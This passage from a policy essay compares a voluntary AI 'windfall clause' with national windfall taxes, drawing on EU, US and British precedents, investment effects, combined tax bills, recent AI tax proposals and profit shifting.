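A national tax mostly benefits the country that collects it. The EU's windfall levy was called a solidarity contribution, and governments could put some of the money towards joint European measures, but none of the uses they reported to the Commission fell under that option. Most governments spent the money on helping their own households and businesses with energy bills.

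The revenue was also spread very unevenly, with Poland, Italy and the Netherlands collecting 72% of it. Germany, the EU's largest economy, had collected only €113 million by June 2024, less than a sixtieth of Poland's total. The imbalance would probably be greater with AI, since most of the leading companies are American and the job losses could be anywhere.

The clause's clearest advantage over a tax is that a contract can direct money to people in any country, whereas a legislature has to justify foreign spending to its own voters. O'Keefe and colleagues add that the best charities often do more good per dollar than governments, partly because governments favour domestic projects. If a government could spend the money better, the distributor could give the money to that government.

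Governments may also need an AI windfall themselves, because they get much of their revenue from taxes on wages. If AI reduced the world's $64 trillion in annual wages by a tenth, and governments had been collecting a quarter of those lost wages in tax, they would lose $1.6 trillion a year. That is about six times what a company earning 2% of GWP would owe under the clause. Governments that had lost so much revenue would be unlikely to send much of the money from a windfall tax abroad.

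### Effects on investment

Economists often favour taxing excess profit because, in principle, it need not discourage any worthwhile investment. Suppose shareholders require an 8% return. If the tax exempts the first 8%, a project that earns 8% before tax still earns 8% after it, so the company goes ahead. An ordinary profits tax also takes part of the normal return. Setting depreciation aside, Hebous and colleagues show that a project funded by shareholders then has to earn

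required return before tax = required return after tax ÷ (1 − tax rate)

The clause works like an ordinary profits tax above its thresholds, because it makes no allowance for the capital a company has used. To leave shareholders with an 8% return, a project would have to earn 10% in the 20% bracket and 16% in the 50% bracket.

Under the clause, a company that earned $2.56 trillion from $1 trillion of capital would owe $268 billion, the same as one that needed $25.6 trillion of data centres to earn it. With an allowance for an 8% return on capital, the first company would have an excess profit of $2.48 trillion and the second only $512 billion. A clause could include such an allowance, but the parties would then have to agree on the value of the company's capital, which is difficult when much of it is software and research.

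Windfall taxes have often been much less efficient in practice than in theory. The Congressional Research Service estimates that the US windfall tax on crude oil reduced domestic production by between 1.2% and 8% from 1980 to 1988. The tax did not apply to imports, so buyers could switch to foreign oil.

Repeated changes to a windfall tax can also discourage investment. The rate of Britain's Energy Profits Levy rose from 25% to 35% and then 38%, while successive governments moved its end date from 2025 to 2028, 2029 and finally 2030, according to *Oil and gas revenues* (2025) by the OBR, Britain's fiscal watchdog. Agence Europe's *Solidarity contribution could distort investment says European Parliament study* reports a similar concern that the EU tax could distort investment if investors expected governments to extend it to other industries.

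The rates in a clause are more predictable than those of a tax, because neither side can change them alone. But the clause doesn't stop a government from adding a tax later, so investors in a signatory would have to allow for both.

A tax on past profits may also fall on the wrong people. Chennells notes in *The windfall tax* that the 1997 tax did not directly reach gains that shareholders had already made. Someone who had bought shares cheaply at privatisation and sold them at a profit paid nothing, while the buyer bore part of the tax. The same could happen with an AI company if early investors sold before a government announced a windfall tax. A clause signed or a tax law passed before they sold would lower the price they received.

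O'Keefe and colleagues also consider the argument that the ideal corporate tax rate is zero, because many shareholders are not rich and workers bear some of the tax's cost. They admit that the clause has the same flaw, and see the clause as an addition to taxes on wealthy individuals. The objection applies about equally to a windfall tax.

### Lobbying, legitimacy and speed

O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a clause would be harder to lobby away than a tax introduced after a windfall, because a signatory would already be bound.

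The history of the US crude oil tax supports part of this argument. Congress amended the tax in nearly every tax law it passed between 1980 and 1988. In 1981 it cut the rate on newly discovered oil and exempted the small wells of independent producers. By 1985 about a third of domestic oil was exempt. Congress repealed the tax in 1988, after years of attempts, though by then it was raising almost nothing. But the industry does not always win. In Britain, governments of both main parties raised the levy's rate and extended its end date.

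The comparison changes if the government passes the tax early, while a windfall still looks unlikely. A contingent tax should provoke little opposition then, for the same reason that a contingent promise costs a company little. Britain is now trying something close to this for oil and gas. Draft legislation published by HMRC (2026), the British tax authority, would charge 35% on revenue from unusually high prices once the current levy ends, by April 2030 at the latest. The price thresholds would rise with consumer price inflation. Oil companies would know the rule before the next price spike, and the government would not have to invent a tax during a crisis.

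A government could write the clause's 2020 brackets into tax law, but a later legislature could repeal that law just as the first large payment fell due. A company that had signed the clause would need the distributor's consent, a victory in court or a new law to escape it. This is an advantage over a tax, but only if a company signs the clause.

Elected governments have a much better claim than a company and a charity to decide how to divide such sums. O'Keefe and colleagues agree that taxes imposed by democratic institutions are often more legitimate. But a Kenyan who loses work to an American AI system has no say in how Congress spends the revenue from an American tax. A private distributor would not automatically give her a say either.

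In 2019 O'Keefe and colleagues called the clause "more presently actionable" than dramatic tax reform, but seven years later no company is publicly known to have signed it. Governments have enacted windfall taxes faster. The EU adopted its solidarity contribution on October 6, 2022 and required governments to implement it by the end of December. President Carter signed the US crude oil tax almost exactly a year after announcing it. Both taxes responded to crises that voters could already feel, so governments may not tax a hypothetical AI windfall as quickly.

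### Whether the clause could delay a tax

A company with a windfall clause could tell legislators that it has already agreed to share its profits and that a tax is unnecessary. O'Keefe and colleagues discuss the related worry that signing would give a company political cover for bad behaviour in general. They reply that many good policies carry this risk, and that the question is whether the clause is worthwhile despite it.

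The objection is stronger than that reply suggests, because the report lists a lower risk of taxation among the benefits to companies of signing. A company that signs for this reason alone gains only if the clause reduces its expected taxes by more than it expects to pay under the clause. In those cases, governments and the distributor together would expect to receive less than if the company had never signed. The public could still benefit overall if the clause avoided a damaging political fight, or if the distributor spent the money much better than a government would.

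O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge another drawback of letting the clause replace a later tax. The parties fix the clause's terms before they know how the economy will change, whereas legislators could set a tax after seeing how many people had lost their jobs.

The authors tentatively recommend that a well-designed global tax with broad legitimacy should replace the clause, but that a badly designed national tax should not. Since no drafter could define the difference decades ahead, they suggest that a signatory should be able to petition an independent international body to decide whether a given tax should replace all or part of its obligation.

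This rule answers the objection in principle, but a company would have good reason to petition whenever any country taxed it. The body's members could rule on hundreds of billions of dollars a year, so they would need at least as much protection from bribery and pressure as the distributor. The contract could reduce their discretion by giving credit only for tax revenue that governments shared with other countries.

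### One company's combined bill

A signatory would owe ordinary corporate tax as well. A company that earned 2% of GWP, or $2.56 trillion, would owe about $538 billion if all of it were taxable in the United States at the federal rate of 21%.

The clause payment may reduce that tax if it counts as a charitable gift. Under rules that took effect in 2026, an American company can deduct only the part of its gifts that falls between 1% and 10% of its taxable income. This company can deduct the part between $25.6 billion and $256 billion, which is $230.4 billion of its $267.5 billion payment.

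| | No deduction | Current deduction rules |
|---|---|---|
| Clause payment | $267.5 billion | $267.5 billion |
| Federal corporate tax | $537.6 billion | $489.2 billion |
| Total | $805.1 billion | $756.7 billion |
| Total as a share of profit | 31.5% | 29.6% |
| Left for the company | $1.75 trillion | $1.80 trillion |

The company can carry the unused deduction forward for up to five years, but this would not help if it owed as much every year. The deduction saves the company $48 billion in tax, so the US Treasury in effect pays 18% of the clause payment. American politicians might object to that if the distributor spent most of the money abroad.

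To qualify for the deduction, the distributor, or the part of it that received the gift, would also generally have to be an American charity. A company might try to avoid the 10% limit by calling the payment a business expense, but it would have to show that it reasonably expected a financial return in proportion to what it paid. That would be very hard to prove for $268 billion a year if its directors had signed the clause to gain goodwill and lower political risk.

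If Congress also imposed a 20% windfall tax on profits above 1% of GWP, the company would owe another $256 billion. With no deductions, its total bill would be $1.06 trillion, or 41% of its profits.

The 2019 paper suggests that the contract could relieve a signatory if the clause and taxes together exceeded a reasonable limit. If the limit were 35% of profits, this company would owe at most $896 billion in total, so the new tax would reduce its clause payment from $268 billion to about $102 billion. The tax would raise $256 billion, nearly two-thirds of it at the expense of the clause's beneficiaries around the world. The limit would therefore give the company's home government a reason to tax more. A contract could avoid this by leaving national windfall taxes out of the calculation, but the company would then pay the full 41%.

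### The same brackets as a law

If every country taxed every company today using the 2020 brackets, the tax would raise only about $1.7 billion. That would come from Saudi Aramco, Alphabet, Nvidia, Apple and Microsoft, the five companies listed earlier with profits above 0.1% of GWP. A compulsory tax would cover more companies than the clause does, but few earn enough to reach the thresholds.

A legislature could set lower thresholds for a tax, because companies would not have to agree to it. If every threshold were cut to a tenth, the same five companies would owe roughly $40 billion a year, and other large companies would owe smaller sums. That is more than the EU's solidarity contribution raised in two years. But the tax would no longer be one on AI windfalls, since the second-largest contributor, after Aramco, would be Alphabet, which still earns most of its money from advertising.

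A law with the original brackets would still collect far less from several competing companies than from a single company with the same combined profits. Legislators could fix this with a lower threshold or an allowance for capital, even after seeing how the industry had developed.

### Proposals to tax AI

Recent proposals would mostly tax AI in some other way. In May 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested to the news site Axios that AI companies pay perhaps 3% of their revenue from model use to the government, which would redistribute it. At their third-quarter rates, OpenAI and Anthropic together bring in $108 billion a year, so a 3% charge on all of it would raise about $3.2 billion a year, while a tax on their annual profits would raise nothing yet.

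A charge on revenue is easy to collect and hard to avoid by reinvesting, but it has some of the faults of the US crude oil tax. It would make each use of AI more expensive, even when the supplier was losing money. If it applied only to companies that sold access to their own models, customers could switch to models they download and run themselves, much as refiners switched to imported oil.

American politicians have suggested several versions. In September 2025 Senator Mark Kelly proposed an AI Horizon Fund, which AI companies would pay into and which would fund things like training and infrastructure. The following month, a report from Senator Bernie Sanders's committee staff called for a "robot tax" on large companies that replace workers with machines. OpenAI's policy paper of April 2026, which also proposed the Public Wealth Fund, suggested relying more on taxes on corporate income,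 capital gains and lasting returns from AI, and raised the idea of taxing automated labour. These proposals don't include the rates and thresholds needed to estimate their revenue.

In *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (2025), the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood consider what governments could tax if machines did nearly all the work. They find that taxes on consumption could become the main source of revenue while AI is displacing workers. Later, if AI systems produced most of the world's output and used a growing share of its resources, taxing what people consumed might not raise enough, and governments might have to tax the AI systems themselves. They compare this to harvesting a growing resource. Taking more now leaves less to grow, so the best tax rate depends on how much people value the future.

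Their analysis suggests that a windfall tax and a windfall clause may both be too narrow. If competition kept AI profits low, neither would raise anything, but a consumption tax could still collect some of customers' gains. Consumption taxes also fall on poor people, though, so the government would have to return much of the money to them.

Hebous and colleagues provide one of the few global estimates of what a broad tax on excess profits would raise. They find that an extra 10% tax on multinational companies' excess profits, with the revenue divided between countries according to sales, would raise the equivalent of 16% of existing corporate tax revenue. The estimate covers all industries and predates the AI boom. It suggests that governments could raise substantial sums without waiting for any company's profits to reach 1% of gross world product.

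### Profits booked abroad

Companies can avoid some of a national windfall tax by moving their profits to low-tax countries. This is fairly easy for a business whose main assets are software and patents, since it can place them in a foreign subsidiary and pay that subsidiary to use them. Hebous and colleagues find that multinationals report their excess profits in a pattern consistent with this practice. Profit shifting was much less of a problem for the wartime taxes. A windfall clause can avoid it by counting the whole group's profits, wherever the company books them.

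If the company with $2.56 trillion in profits booked half of them in a country that taxed them at 5%, and the United States did not tax that half, its total corporate tax would fall from $538 billion to $333 billion. A worldwide minimum rate of 15% would raise the total to $461 billion.

More than 130 countries agreed in 2021 on a 15% minimum tax on corporate profits, and many now apply it to groups with annual revenue of at least €750 million. If a group pays less than 15% in one country, other countries can charge the difference. But in January 2026, governments agreed to exempt American-owned groups from the main rules that allow this, because the United States has its own minimum tax on foreign profits, at roughly 12.6% to 14%. A country where an American company books its profits can still charge its own 15% minimum.

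The minimum tax gives companies less reason to move profits between countries, but it does little of what a windfall clause is meant to do. Its rate doesn't rise when profits become extreme, and the revenue goes mainly to countries where companies book profits or have their headquarters, rather than to those where people have lost their jobs.

Another part of the 2021 agreement would have given more to the countries where customers live by letting them tax a quarter of a very large company's profits above 10% of its revenue. If our company had revenue of $6.4 trillion, its profits above that threshold would be $1.92 trillion, and those countries could tax $480 billion of them. At a 21% rate, they could collect about $101 billion. The plan needed American support to take effect, and in January 2025 the Trump administration declared that the agreement had no force in the United States.

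A country could act alone by taxing a share of the company's worldwide excess profits in proportion to its sales there. Hebous's *Has the Time Come for Excess Profit Taxes?* makes the case for dividing profits by sales but calls for international coordination, since taxes imposed by single countries face profit shifting and tax competition. Basing the tax on worldwide profits would deal with much of the profit shifting, but Hebous and colleagues warn that a country acting alone would probably breach its tax treaties. It might also face retaliation. In 2025 Congress drafted extra taxes on investors from countries whose taxes it considered unfair to American companies, and dropped them only after the other G7 countries agreed to the exemption from the minimum tax.

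Even if every country adopted this method, each country's revenue would depend on its share of the company's sales instead of its need. With a 20% tax on profits above 1% of GWP, a country with 3% of the sales would collect $7.7 billion. A poor country with 0.1% would collect $256 million, however many of its workers the company's AI had replaced.
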